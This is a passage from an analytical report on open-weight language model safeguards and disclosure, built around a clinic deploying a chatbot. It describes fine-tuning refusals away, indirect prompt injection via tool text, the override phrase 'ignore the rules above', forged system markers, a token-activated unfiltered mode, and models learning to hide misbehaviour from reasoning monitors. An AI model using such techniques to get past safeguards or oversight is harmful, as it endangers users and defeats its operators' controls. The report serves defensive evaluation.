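| Safety gap | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The two models look almost equally harmless with their safeguards intact, and the difference between them appears only after the safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found this across the Llama 3 family and in Qwen 2.5, and in both the gap widened as the models grew.

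The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, because it complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others even before alteration. This shows a weakness in the measure, because a small gap can mean either that a model has low accuracy or that its safeguards were poor to begin with. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 that complied with 40 per cent of dangerous requests before alteration and 90 per cent after would have a gap of only 0.40. That is smaller than the gap of the smallest model in the table, although the hypothetical model would be more dangerous both before and after. Developers should therefore publish the capability figures from before and after alteration along with the difference.

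The absolute numbers are also rough. A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so it would still show some "dangerous capability" if it complied with every request. And one of the removal methods made the models' answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, which the product of accuracy and compliance does not measure. The measure is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether any one of them is safe to release.

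### Claims that safeguards will last

Researchers have proposed several ways to train models so that their safeguards survive later fine-tuning, and some developers may be tempted to advertise the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, however, that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

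In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and other researchers found through several case studies that safeguards meant to resist tampering are very difficult to test, and that tests can easily make them appear more durable than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues draw on that work when they note that small differences in training settings can defeat such safeguards. A developer might try one attack fifty times, see it fail every time and still know very little about whether a slightly different attack would work.

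Qi and the other researchers recommend tying each claim to a well-defined threat model, a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker has and can do. For example, a developer could say that its safeguards withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning on a specified type of data, over a specified range of settings. Others can test that claim and may find it false, but they can't test the claim "Our safeguards are tamper-resistant" because it has no threat model.

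Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can make removal slower and more expensive. This could still be worthwhile, since it might put removal beyond casual attackers, but it does not justify calling a safeguard permanent.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before training begins. Unlike teaching a finished model to refuse, this keeps the model from learning the material, so the model cannot reproduce it.

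In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filtering removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In the other version, a second, more discerning filter reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

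The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second defence helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Their models were also small and were never trained as chatbots. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a more capable model could work out some of the filtered information from general science.

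How much data a filter removes also seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Halving the data on a subject is much weaker than removing it, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the developer reduced the hazardous data or removed it, so they struggle to compare such results.

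Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as they do in cybersecurity and medicine. The clinic would not want a developer to filter out knowledge of dangerous doses, which its chatbot needs in order to warn patients. It might also want to check that a strict filter for biological threats had not removed ordinary material on infectious diseases.

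### What a developer can honestly claim

A developer cannot promise that its safeguards will survive every change a deployer makes to the weights, but it can report what happened when it fine-tuned the model itself. A useful statement for the clinic would include the results of several runs on ordinary data with the recommended settings. It would include the worst run, because an average would hide the variation that Cao and colleagues found, and list the kinds of data the developer did not try. A developer that has run no such tests can say so and tell deployers to assume that refusals may weaken.

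For people judging the release, the developer can report the score of the most dangerous version it managed to make. It should also state the assumed attacker's skills and budget, the areas tested, the models used for comparison and the date. The date matters because almost any model can become "no more dangerous than existing open-weight models" if its release is delayed long enough. The developer does not have to explain how it made the dangerous version. OpenAI, for example, published its scores but only outlined its methods and did not release the altered weights.

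The clinic cannot rely on either statement for the copy it uses, because the developer has never seen the nurses' answers and does not know how training on them will change the model. To find out, the clinic would have to give the model the same harmful requests, harmless requests and medical questions before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers.

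## What a useful disclosure contains

A developer can measure all of these limits and still leave deployers uninformed if it does not explain them in the documents it publishes with the weights.

Those documents go by several names. A model card describes the model, while a system card also covers the service-level safeguards the developer runs around it. A technical report explains how the developer built the model and how well it performs, mainly for other researchers. Developers use these terms loosely. The gpt-oss model card, for example, has several pages on architecture and training that would fit equally well in a technical report.

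In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release a short document, called a model card, with a trained model. The card would state what the model is for and how well it works in different conditions and for different groups of people.

The difference between a model card and a system card matters especially for open weights, because results in a system card hold only for the developer's own service. OpenAI called the gpt-oss document a model card because there was no single system to describe. Unless OpenAI notes otherwise, its results describe the models' default performance, before a deployer has added or changed anything.

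### A test for limitation statements

A deployer can act on a disclosed limitation if the developer states five things: which safeguard it affects, the condition under which that safeguard fails or is untested, the measured result, the configuration tested, and what the deployer should do.

A disclosure can easily leave out the configuration, which includes the version of the weights, the system prompt, the settings and any filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) uses only one sentence to give the results of Concordia AI's shutdown test both with and without the provider's guardrails.

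Settings can matter as much as filters. The gpt-oss models reason in writing before they answer, and the deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On the harder HealthBench conversations, the larger model scored 22.8 at low and 30.0 at high. On another subset, which several physicians had validated, the setting made almost no difference (90.6 at low and 89.9 at high). Because OpenAI published the scores for every setting, a clinic that wants quick replies can see roughly how much quality it would lose by choosing the low setting.

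Suppose that a model card contains this invented warning: "The model may sometimes provide unsafe information. Deployers should use it responsibly." The clinic cannot do anything with it. A usable version, also invented, including its numbers, might read:

> The model refuses requests for overdose information less reliably in long conversations. In our English tests, it gave the information in 2 per cent of 400 conversations when the user asked in the first message, and in 15 per cent of another 400 when the user asked after 20 messages. We tested the released weights at the medium reasoning setting, with our default system prompt and no filter. We did not test other languages or fine-tuned copies. If people at risk of self-harm may use your service, we recommend checking every answer with a guard model and passing long conversations to a member of staff.

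From this, the clinic would know that it needs a guard model and someone to take over long conversations, and that it has to run its own tests if it serves patients in Portuguese or fine-tunes the model. A developer could not write a statement of about a hundred words for every combination of topic, language and setting, so it would have to choose. The best candidates are probably large failures that a deployer would be unlikely to find in a few days of trying the model.

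A developer that has not tested something can still make a useful disclosure by saying so. Deployers then know which tests they have to do themselves.

### The gpt-oss card against the test

In its broadest warning, OpenAI says that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match its own services, but it does not specify which deployers, which safeguards, or how much difference the safeguards make. A clinic can conclude only that it may need to add something. A list of the filters on OpenAI's service, with test results with and without each one, would help the clinic decide which to install first.

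OpenAI is much more specific about how well the models follow a deployer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The table shows the share of attempts that each model resisted, with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini for comparison.

| What the user tried to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | 83% | 88% | 99% |
| Make the model announce "access granted" against the system prompt | 78% | 64% | 92% |
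| Obtain a phrase that the deployer's instructions ruled out | 91% | 66% | 91% |
| Obtain a password from the deployer's instructions | 100% | 95% | 95% |

OpenAI explains that the gpt-oss models withstand known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini but are generally worse at stopping users from overriding the system message, so a deployer may be less able to prevent a jailbreak by writing stricter instructions. It adds that deployers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. The passage has all five parts, but the advice is incomplete because fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

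The tests used artificial phrases and passwords, so they do not show how often a patient could talk the chatbot out of a rule about medicines. But the smaller model produced the forbidden phrase in about a third of attempts, which is still a good reason for the clinic to be careful with it. If the system prompt tells the chatbot never to recommend a dose, the clinic should have another way to enforce that rule.

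The card also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, the larger model avoided unsafe answers about self-harm 99.5 per cent of the time. On a newer set, with longer and more realistic conversations, the figure was 95.0 per cent when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 91.0 per cent when they asked for instructions. A developer that published only the first figure would report a failure rate of 0.5 per cent and leave out the 9 per cent failure rate on harder requests for instructions.

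OpenAI published both sets and warned that the older one is no longer useful because recent models score close to the maximum. OpenAI made the newer set difficult on purpose, so the clinic should not expect 9 per cent of real requests for self-harm instructions to succeed. But the newer results are the better guide to whether the clinic needs a filter, since patients in distress may well have long conversations with the chatbot.

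A disclosure can describe limits on knowledge in the same form. OpenAI gave the models about 4,000 short factual questions without letting them search the internet. The larger model answered 16.8 per cent correctly and 78.2 per cent incorrectly, and the smaller one answered 6.7 per cent correctly and 91.4 per cent incorrectly. The smaller model's figures add up to 98.1 per cent, so it apparently almost never declined to answer when it did not know the answer. OpenAI notes that looking information up tends to reduce such errors. The questions were not medical, but the clinic could reasonably decide to connect its chatbot to a database of medicines rather than have it answer from memory.

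### Disclosing how a model reasons and who checks it

The reasoning that the gpt-oss models write before answering needs its own warning. OpenAI tells deployers not to show it to users without filtering, moderating or summarising it first, because it can contain invented statements and language that would break OpenAI's safety policies. A patient who asks about a headache might otherwise read the model's speculation about a brain tumour, even if the final answer recommends rest and water.

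This warning has a clear condition and action but no measured result, so the clinic does not know how common unsuitable reasoning is. It may not need to know, because the action is easy. The gpt-oss message format labels reasoning and final answers differently, so software that handles the format correctly can display only the answers.

OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of either gpt-oss model. In earlier research, it had found that reading a model's reasoning can help to detect misbehaviour, but that a model trained directly against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It hopes that deployers will build systems to monitor the reasoning. For the clinic, this makes the reasoning unfit for patients to read but more useful to the staff or software checking the chatbot.

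Tse and colleagues recommend that model and system cards disclose whether the model uses extended internal reasoning, whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. They are mainly worried that a model could form a harmful intention in its reasoning while its answers remain compliant, which a monitor that checks only the answers would miss. The clinic would probably face a more ordinary problem, such as a warning about a drug interaction that appears in the model's reasoning but not in its answer.

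The recommendation needs some adjustment for open weights, because the developer will not be running the monitor on the clinic's server. The developer can still easily state whether the model reasons at length, and it could report which kinds of monitoring it tried on the model and how much each one missed. OpenAI's card does the first of these well, since it documents all three reasoning settings. On monitoring, the card's advice on reasoning encourages deployers to monitor but gives no estimate of what a monitor would catch.

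A good card would also warn the clinic that fine-tuning the model to produce tidy, reassuring reasoning might recreate the problem OpenAI had tried to avoid. Because the reasoning can repeat what patients have written, the clinic would need to protect any stored copies as carefully as the patients' messages.

### Other developers' documents

The Inkling model card's advice on medical decisions partly passes the test. It includes a condition and several actions, but no result showing how far Inkling falls short in medicine. Meta's disclosure that it had not tried malicious fine-tuning on its Code World Model is a good example of an "untested" statement, because Meta gave its reason, which readers can dispute. The disclosure is more useful to people judging the release than to a deployer.

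DeepSeek now has a written list of what its cards must contain. In its policy of 3 December 2026, the company commits to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, the cards and reports must cover at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
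- its architecture, the types of input and output it handles, its context length (how much text it can process at once) and its number of parameters
- the distribution channels and licence terms
- the intended uses and known limitations
- the data used in training, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the areas of risk covered, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), the main conclusions and the reasons for release

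The last item is the most valuable addition because it commits DeepSeek to explaining its decision as well as reporting scores. DeepSeek also describes the model card as a way to give deployers the information they need to use the model safely in their own setting.

The list does not guarantee that deployers will get this information. Under "known limitations", DeepSeek could report five measured failures or write one sentence about possible mistakes, and the list does not require it to state the configuration behind a result. DeepSeek could easily fix this omission, because the tests without guardrails that 刘 describes will already have given it the results a deployer needs. A card could also satisfy every item without reporting any results on medical advice, because the policy's areas of risk do not include it.

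Even so, the policy clearly improves on what DeepSeek offered before. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* describes an earlier document in which the company explained how it filters training data and warned of "hallucination" and "abuse". The policy now requires results and reasons, which is much more than naming a risk.

### How much developers publish

The best comparative evidence covers transparency in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

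Companies that published their main model's weights tended to score higher than those that did not, but their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and IBM and AI21 Labs together averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Mistral was in the lowest group, which averaged 15. Meta's score had fallen by 29 points since the previous year, and Mistral's by 37.

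Part of the overall fall may be because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the index's indicators for 2025. But some of the fall was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but it did not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, so a low score may understate what a company would reveal if asked. A clinic, however, has to work from what the company has already published.

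The total score is only a rough guide to whether a model's documents would help a deployer. Several indicators are directly relevant, such as whether the developer measures and discloses the effect of its safety training, recommends ways for those who build on the model to protect against attacks, and provides documentation for responsible use. Others concern water consumption, the organisation chart and the cost of training, so a company could gain many points without telling the clinic anything it could use.

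Disclosures about training data, for example, matter more to others than to the clinic. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes DeepSeek's statement that some web pages used to train V3's base version contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This is unusually frank, and competitors and researchers would want to know it, but the clinic could not use it to change anything about its chatbot.

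Outsiders usually learn much less about training data than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. This leaves deployers dependent on the developer's test results. But Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a developer trained its model on the same harmful requests it later used to test refusals, the refusal rate would be misleadingly high.

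Özcan and colleagues describe similar gaps as of mid-2025, though they do not score documentation. Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of what its models could do. Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard for assessing open releases. A clinic may therefore find two models' model cards hard to compare, because the developers ran different tests under different conditions.

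The clinic could not fill the gaps in the developer's card from the public reports of leading Chinese hospitals that have deployed DeepSeek, an open-weight model. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such reports and found that none of the hospitals presented details of an evaluation, and that they tended to emphasise high performance and report few risks. Some may have run tests without publishing them, but that would not help the clinic either.

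### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A developer could object that a detailed list of weaknesses would also help attackers. This objection is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can fix a fault before announcing it. With open weights, any notice that reaches deployers will also reach attackers, who may act on it sooner.

On the other hand, an attacker can download the same weights, try as many requests as they like without anyone noticing, and use whatever works against the clinic's chatbot, so a published weakness mostly saves them time. The clinic probably gains more from the disclosure than attackers do, because it has fewer staff to search for weaknesses and more to lose from missing one. This judgement about relative effort would be hard to test directly, though.

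Developers can also publish how often attacks on a model's safeguards succeed without explaining how to carry them out. A clinic told that skilled attackers succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, for example, would have enough reason not to rely on the model's refusals.

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show that outsiders can check such results even when the methods stay private. OpenAI published its scores and gave unpublished details of its training data and methods to three outside reviewers: the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It ran new tests, stated its assumptions about attackers more clearly and reported refusals in more detail. It also listed the urgent recommendations it had not followed.

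The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the reviewers. Wan and colleagues give credit to companies that publish the prompts and code needed to repeat their risk evaluations, so a developer that withholds them for safety loses that credit. That loss seems worth accepting for tests of weapons knowledge. Withholding material is much harder to justify for a test of whether a model gives sound advice about missed doses, because the questions wouldn't help an attacker.

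A developer can't publish failure rates and withhold methods when the condition that weakens a safeguard is itself the method for getting past it. The clinic learns from the invented statement about overdose information that refusals weaken after 20 messages, but a determined user could learn from it to keep talking. The developer could write "in long conversations" instead of giving the number, and the clinic would still know to add a guard model. The developer could not be as vague about a language, because a clinic with Somali-speaking patients needs to know whether the safeguards are weak in Somali. But keeping the language secret would protect very little, because translating a request is such an obvious thing to try.

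A short text that reliably switched off a model's refusals would be a better candidate for secrecy. Publishing it would give everyone a working attack, but a vague description would leave deployers unable to block it. The developer could first prepare a filter or corrected weights, then release the fix with a general description of the fault. For findings that affect national security, Özcan and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes act as intermediaries, turning sensitive results into guidance without exposing the vulnerabilities.

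Withholding everything is much harder to defend. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had assessed its models for serious risks and kept the results private. Attackers could still download the models and look for weaknesses. A hospital checking the models for the same weaknesses would have had to repeat work DeepSeek had reportedly already done, probably with less expertise.

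## Tools that change the model's own behaviour

A clinic that knows where a model's safeguards fall short still needs a way to change the model's behaviour. It can write instructions for the model or train it further, and researchers have also built models that adjust their refusals to a written policy. All of these tools can make a model refuse more or less, so a deployer can use them to customise the safeguards or to remove them.

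### Customising safeguards or removing them

Customising a model's safeguards means changing what it refuses so that it follows a policy the deployer has chosen, while removing them means making it refuse nothing, or almost nothing. The two differ in purpose and result, but both can be done in the same way, by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse.

The result is easier to test. *RISA* (2026), which describes a way to correct refusals without changing the weights, distinguishes two errors. A model under-refuses when it answers a harmful request, and over-refuses when it refuses a harmless one that sounds dangerous. Both errors are relative to a "target refusal policy", so the right response can differ between deployers.

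A security firm that tests its clients' networks needs a model that refuses less. Its policy might allow code that exploits a known software flaw, but not instructions for making a nerve agent. Suppose the firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 answers about software flaws. If the model then helps with exploits but still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the firm has customised it. If the model helps with both, the firm has removed safeguards it meant to keep.

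A homework app for children needs a model that refuses more, for example when a child asks for gambling tips or a crash diet. But more refusals do not always make a product safer. A ten-year-old may ask about puberty, or write that an adult is hurting her, and a model that refuses to discuss bodies or violence would leave her without help. The app's developers have to test for over-refusal as carefully as the security firm tests for under-refusal.

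Purpose is much harder to check. A criminal can follow the same recipe as the security firm, and nobody can tell from the resulting weights why someone made them. If an honest firm republishes its copy, people with harmful purposes can then download it.

Removing the refusals first and writing new rules afterwards does not work well either. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o to stop refusing, then gave it written safety rules. Its general ability to follow instructions hardly changed (from 9.03 to 8.98 on a ten-point scale), but 24.1 per cent of its answers were helpful and broke the rules, compared with 0.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-4o under the same rules. The altered model also gave more helpful answers within the rules (51.9 against 32.8 per cent), which is presumably why people want such models. But a security firm that downloads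 an "uncensored" derivative should not expect a system prompt to restore the refusals it wants to keep.

### The system prompt and the order of authority

Writing a system prompt is the easiest way to customise a model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. From most to least authority, the levels are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message comes from whoever runs the model, and the developer message comes from whoever builds an application on it, not from the company that trained it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain what a search engine or database returned. A clinic that runs the model on its own server can write both the system and the developer message.

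This order comes from the model's training, and no separate program enforces it. OpenAI collected examples in which messages from different roles contradicted each other and trained the model to follow the message with more authority.

Tool messages rank lowest because they are meant to supply information, but they can also contain instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside an organisation, followed by an email that implicitly asks for them. The clinic's chatbot might look up a medicine on a web page where someone has hidden a line telling it to recommend a particular brand. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can happen without the patient doing anything wrong.

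The gpt-oss prompt format, harmony, uses special markers to show where each message begins and ends and which role it comes from. If the clinic's software instead joins its rules and the patient's question into one block of plain text, the model has no reliable sign of where the clinic's text ends. An instruction from the patient to "ignore the rules above" may then carry as much authority as the rules themselves.

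Software can also make the opposite mistake and pass on special markers that a patient has typed, which would let the patient forge a system message. Cruder forgeries use ordinary words. For example, *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to respect the hierarchy, includes text with lines labelled as system instructions, high priority numbers and a demand for a secret PIN.

Other formatting mistakes are harder to notice, such as failing to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, as OpenAI says software should. OpenAI gives no figure for how much worse its models perform when the format is wrong, so a clinic with a disappointing chatbot may not know whether the problem is the model or its own software. A developer could help by publishing a few sample conversations with the exact text the model should receive, so that deployers can check their software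 against them.

### How well open-weight models keep to the order

The smaller gpt-oss model is weaker than o4-mini at following a deployer's instructions, and its performance also depends on where the deployer puts a rule. At withholding a forbidden phrase, it scored 66 per cent when the rule was in the developer message and 79 per cent when it was in the system message. The larger model did equally well either way. A clinic using the smaller model should try putting its most important rules in the system message.

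*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. The researchers ran 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions five times on each of 32 model configurations, 13 of them open-weight. In some scenarios, the user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, the user made an ordinary request, but a tool returned text containing an unauthorised instruction. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction, with the closed model GPT 5.4 for comparison.

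| Model | User against system prompt | Tool text against user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (closed, medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Open-weight models averaged 78.6 per cent in conflicts with users and 55.5 per cent in conflicts with tool text, while closed models averaged 88.7 and 79.3 per cent. The conflicts caused most of the failures, since the models passed more than 96 per cent of similar tests without one. An open-weight model can come close to the best closed ones, as Gemma did, but turning off its reasoning to save time can lower its scores. If the clinic's chatbot reads web pages or emails, the tool-text scores matter more, and Qwen3 would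 be a poor choice.

McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company with an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. They did not test gpt-oss or newer models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Each scenario also had only one user message, so the results do not show what happens when a patient keeps arguing.

Better wording in the system prompt can make a model much more likely to obey a rule. On a matched set of scenarios, models obeyed a plainly stated rule 78.3 per cent of the time on average. When the system prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override the rule, they obeyed it 93.2 per cent of the time. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 73.8 to 96.0 per cent, and Qwen3's from 33.1 to 70.6. A developer that knows which wording works best for its model could save deployers some trial and error by publishing it.

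Warnings about tool text were less dependable. A detailed warning raised Gemma 4 31B's score, with reasoning on, from 84.2 to 99.5 per cent, but left Qwen3's at about 5 per cent.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Across all 32 configurations, models kept to limits on topic and tone 93.8 per cent of the time, but they kept required details in a record only 68.7 per cent of the time when users asked them to leave those details out. A clinic can probably use a system prompt to keep its chatbot off the subject of football, but it should be more careful about relying on one to make sure every appointment reminder includes the instruction to fast.

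### Fine-tuning as a supplied tool

If a system prompt is not enough, the clinic can fine-tune the model. The developer can make this easier by supplying a recipe, which contains code and settings for a training run. These specify details such as how to format the examples, which weights to train, how large each adjustment should be and when to stop.

Many recipes use LoRA, which is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

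new matrix = W + B × A

A reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and B expands that list to the size of the output. Whoever trains the model chooses the list's length, which is called the rank. If W takes in *m* numbers and produces *n*, it contains *m* × *n* weights, while A and B together contain only rank × (*m* + *n*).

In gpt-oss, one matrix in each layer takes in 2,880 numbers and produces 4,096 (64 "query heads" of 64 numbers each). At rank 8, the count is:

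- original matrix: 2,880 × 4,096 = 11,796,480 weights
- LoRA matrices: 8 × (2,880 + 4,096) = 55,808 weights

The clinic would therefore train about 0.5 per cent as many weights for this matrix. Doubling the rank would double the number of added weights and let training change the model in more ways.

The added weights can stay in a separate file, which the clinic can delete to get the original model back. Several teams can share one copy of the base model and keep only their own added weights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The clinic could have one file for medicine questions and another for appointments. It would still have to test both, because a small file can change behaviour a great deal, and even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

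A clinic without suitable hardware can use a hosted fine-tuning service, such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab sells. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers supply their own data and training code while Tinker handles the infrastructure. The company also publishes a "cookbook" of recipes. Hosting matters most for very large models. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion parameters (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026), more than eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss model.

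The clinic would have to upload its training data, which is a drawback because it chose an open-weight model to keep patients' messages on its own server. It would need to remove anything that could identify a patient from the nurses' answers before uploading them, or use only invented examples.

Hosting also gives the developer some control before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines lists hosted fine-tuning as one stage in gradually widening access to a model. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that customers could fine-tune Inkling 2 Small on Tinker when the company launched it in November 2026, a week before its weights were due to come out.

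Fine-tuning is also starting to need less skill. In an example from the company, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-4B, by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error on new data by about 15 per cent. That figure measures how well the model learned its task, but a clinic would also need to know whether the model still refused the requests it should. As training gets easier, more people will fine-tune models without knowing to check this.

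A developer that supplies a recipe should therefore supply safety tests with it. These should at least include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and attempts by users to override the system prompt. The developer should publish the original model's score on each test alongside the results of its own repeated training runs, so that a clinic can tell a real drop in score from random variation between runs.

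Such tests can be cheap to run. McCauley and colleagues report that running their whole benchmark on two versions of Gemma 4 26B took less than an hour and cost about $3 in computing. Writing good tests costs more, and it makes more sense for one developer to do it than for thousands of deployers. The clinic would still have to write its own medical questions.

### Models that follow a safety policy at run time

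Ideally, a deployer could write down what its model should and should not do, and the model would adjust without further training. Zhang and colleagues tried to build such a model. The written policy, which they call a safety config, goes in the system prompt. One of their configs, for a game company, allows scenes with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs.

The researchers defined eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A policy can allow or forbid each category, which gives 256 combinations. They used ten templates to turn these into up to 2,560 written policies. For each training prompt, they generated several answers and scored them under different policies. An answer received a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for failing to address the request and a small one for content that was risky but allowed. They then trained the model on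 122,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the smaller penalty.

They scored each answer by multiplying its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it followed the policy and by −1 if it did not, then averaged the scores. A refusal scores 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on policies of the kinds used in training.

| Version of the model | Score | Helpful, within policy | Helpful, against policy |
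|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the policy in its prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Refusals removed, with the policy in its prompt | −0.094 | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Trained to follow policies | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |

The training more than doubled the share of helpful answers within the policy, but also the share that broke it. In the score, one helpful violation cancels out one equally helpful permitted answer. That may suit a game company, but a clinic would probably not accept one dangerous answer about insulin in exchange for one good answer about hay fever. When the trained model also checked its own answers and replaced those it classified as unsafe with refusals, violations fell to 3.0 per cent and helpful permitted answers to 45.5 per cent.

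The trained model did somewhat worse on policies involving kinds of risk that Zhang and colleagues had left out of its training, and 8.0 per cent of its answers under those policies were helpful violations. Human reviewers found the same rate on 200 prompts written for five realistic organisations. The model's general abilities fell by about one point out of 100.

Training a model to rank the deployer's instructions first does not seem to teach it to apply a detailed policy, and the ranking does not help much if the model is bad at this. Zhang and colleagues believe that GPT-4o mini had such training, yet its score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when they added the policies to its prompt.

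Other researchers have tried to avoid long written policies. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents each safety rule as a few learned tokens, which a deployer can combine as needed while the model's weights stay fixed. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a second network that produces LoRA weights for whichever policies the deployer selects. With every policy switched on, the share of safe responses from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 80.0 to 97.6 per cent. Putting the policies in the prompt instead achieved 93.6 per cent and used more than three times as many tokens per answer. Switching a policy off generally made the model less safe in that category, though much less so for violence, which the original model had already learned to refuse.

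Zhang and colleagues intended their model for a hosted service, where the provider would review each policy before applying it and end users could not write their own. When the weights are public, whoever runs the model can write the policy without that review. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) trains several modes into one model. One is an unfiltered mode for safety testers, as *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) explains. If a developer published such a model, anyone who learned its token could turn that mode on.

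People can already fine-tune refusals away, so a configurable model would give a determined attacker little new ability, but it would make removing refusals as easy as typing a sentence. A developer could limit this by making only some refusals configurable, such as those about violence in fiction. The model could be trained to keep others, such as those about biological weapons, regardless of the policy, though fine-tuning could still remove them.

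It is unclear whether any widely used open-weight chat model offers this kind of configuration. The gpt-oss models come fairly close, since OpenAI describes the order of authority as a way for deployers to control guardrails. But OpenAI trained them to follow its own safety policies by default, and its model card includes no test of how accurately they follow a different policy. For now, a clinic that writes a detailed safety policy into its system prompt has to test how much of it the model will follow.

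The table compares the tools from the deployer's side. If the deployer runs its own copy, the developer cannot undo any of these changes.

| Tool | What it changes | Skill needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions the model reads before the user's messages | Clear writing, and software that uses the right format | The deployer, by editing it; users can sometimes override it |
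| LoRA add-on | A small set of added weights | Some programming, good examples and safety tests | The deployer, by deleting the add-on, if it kept it separate |
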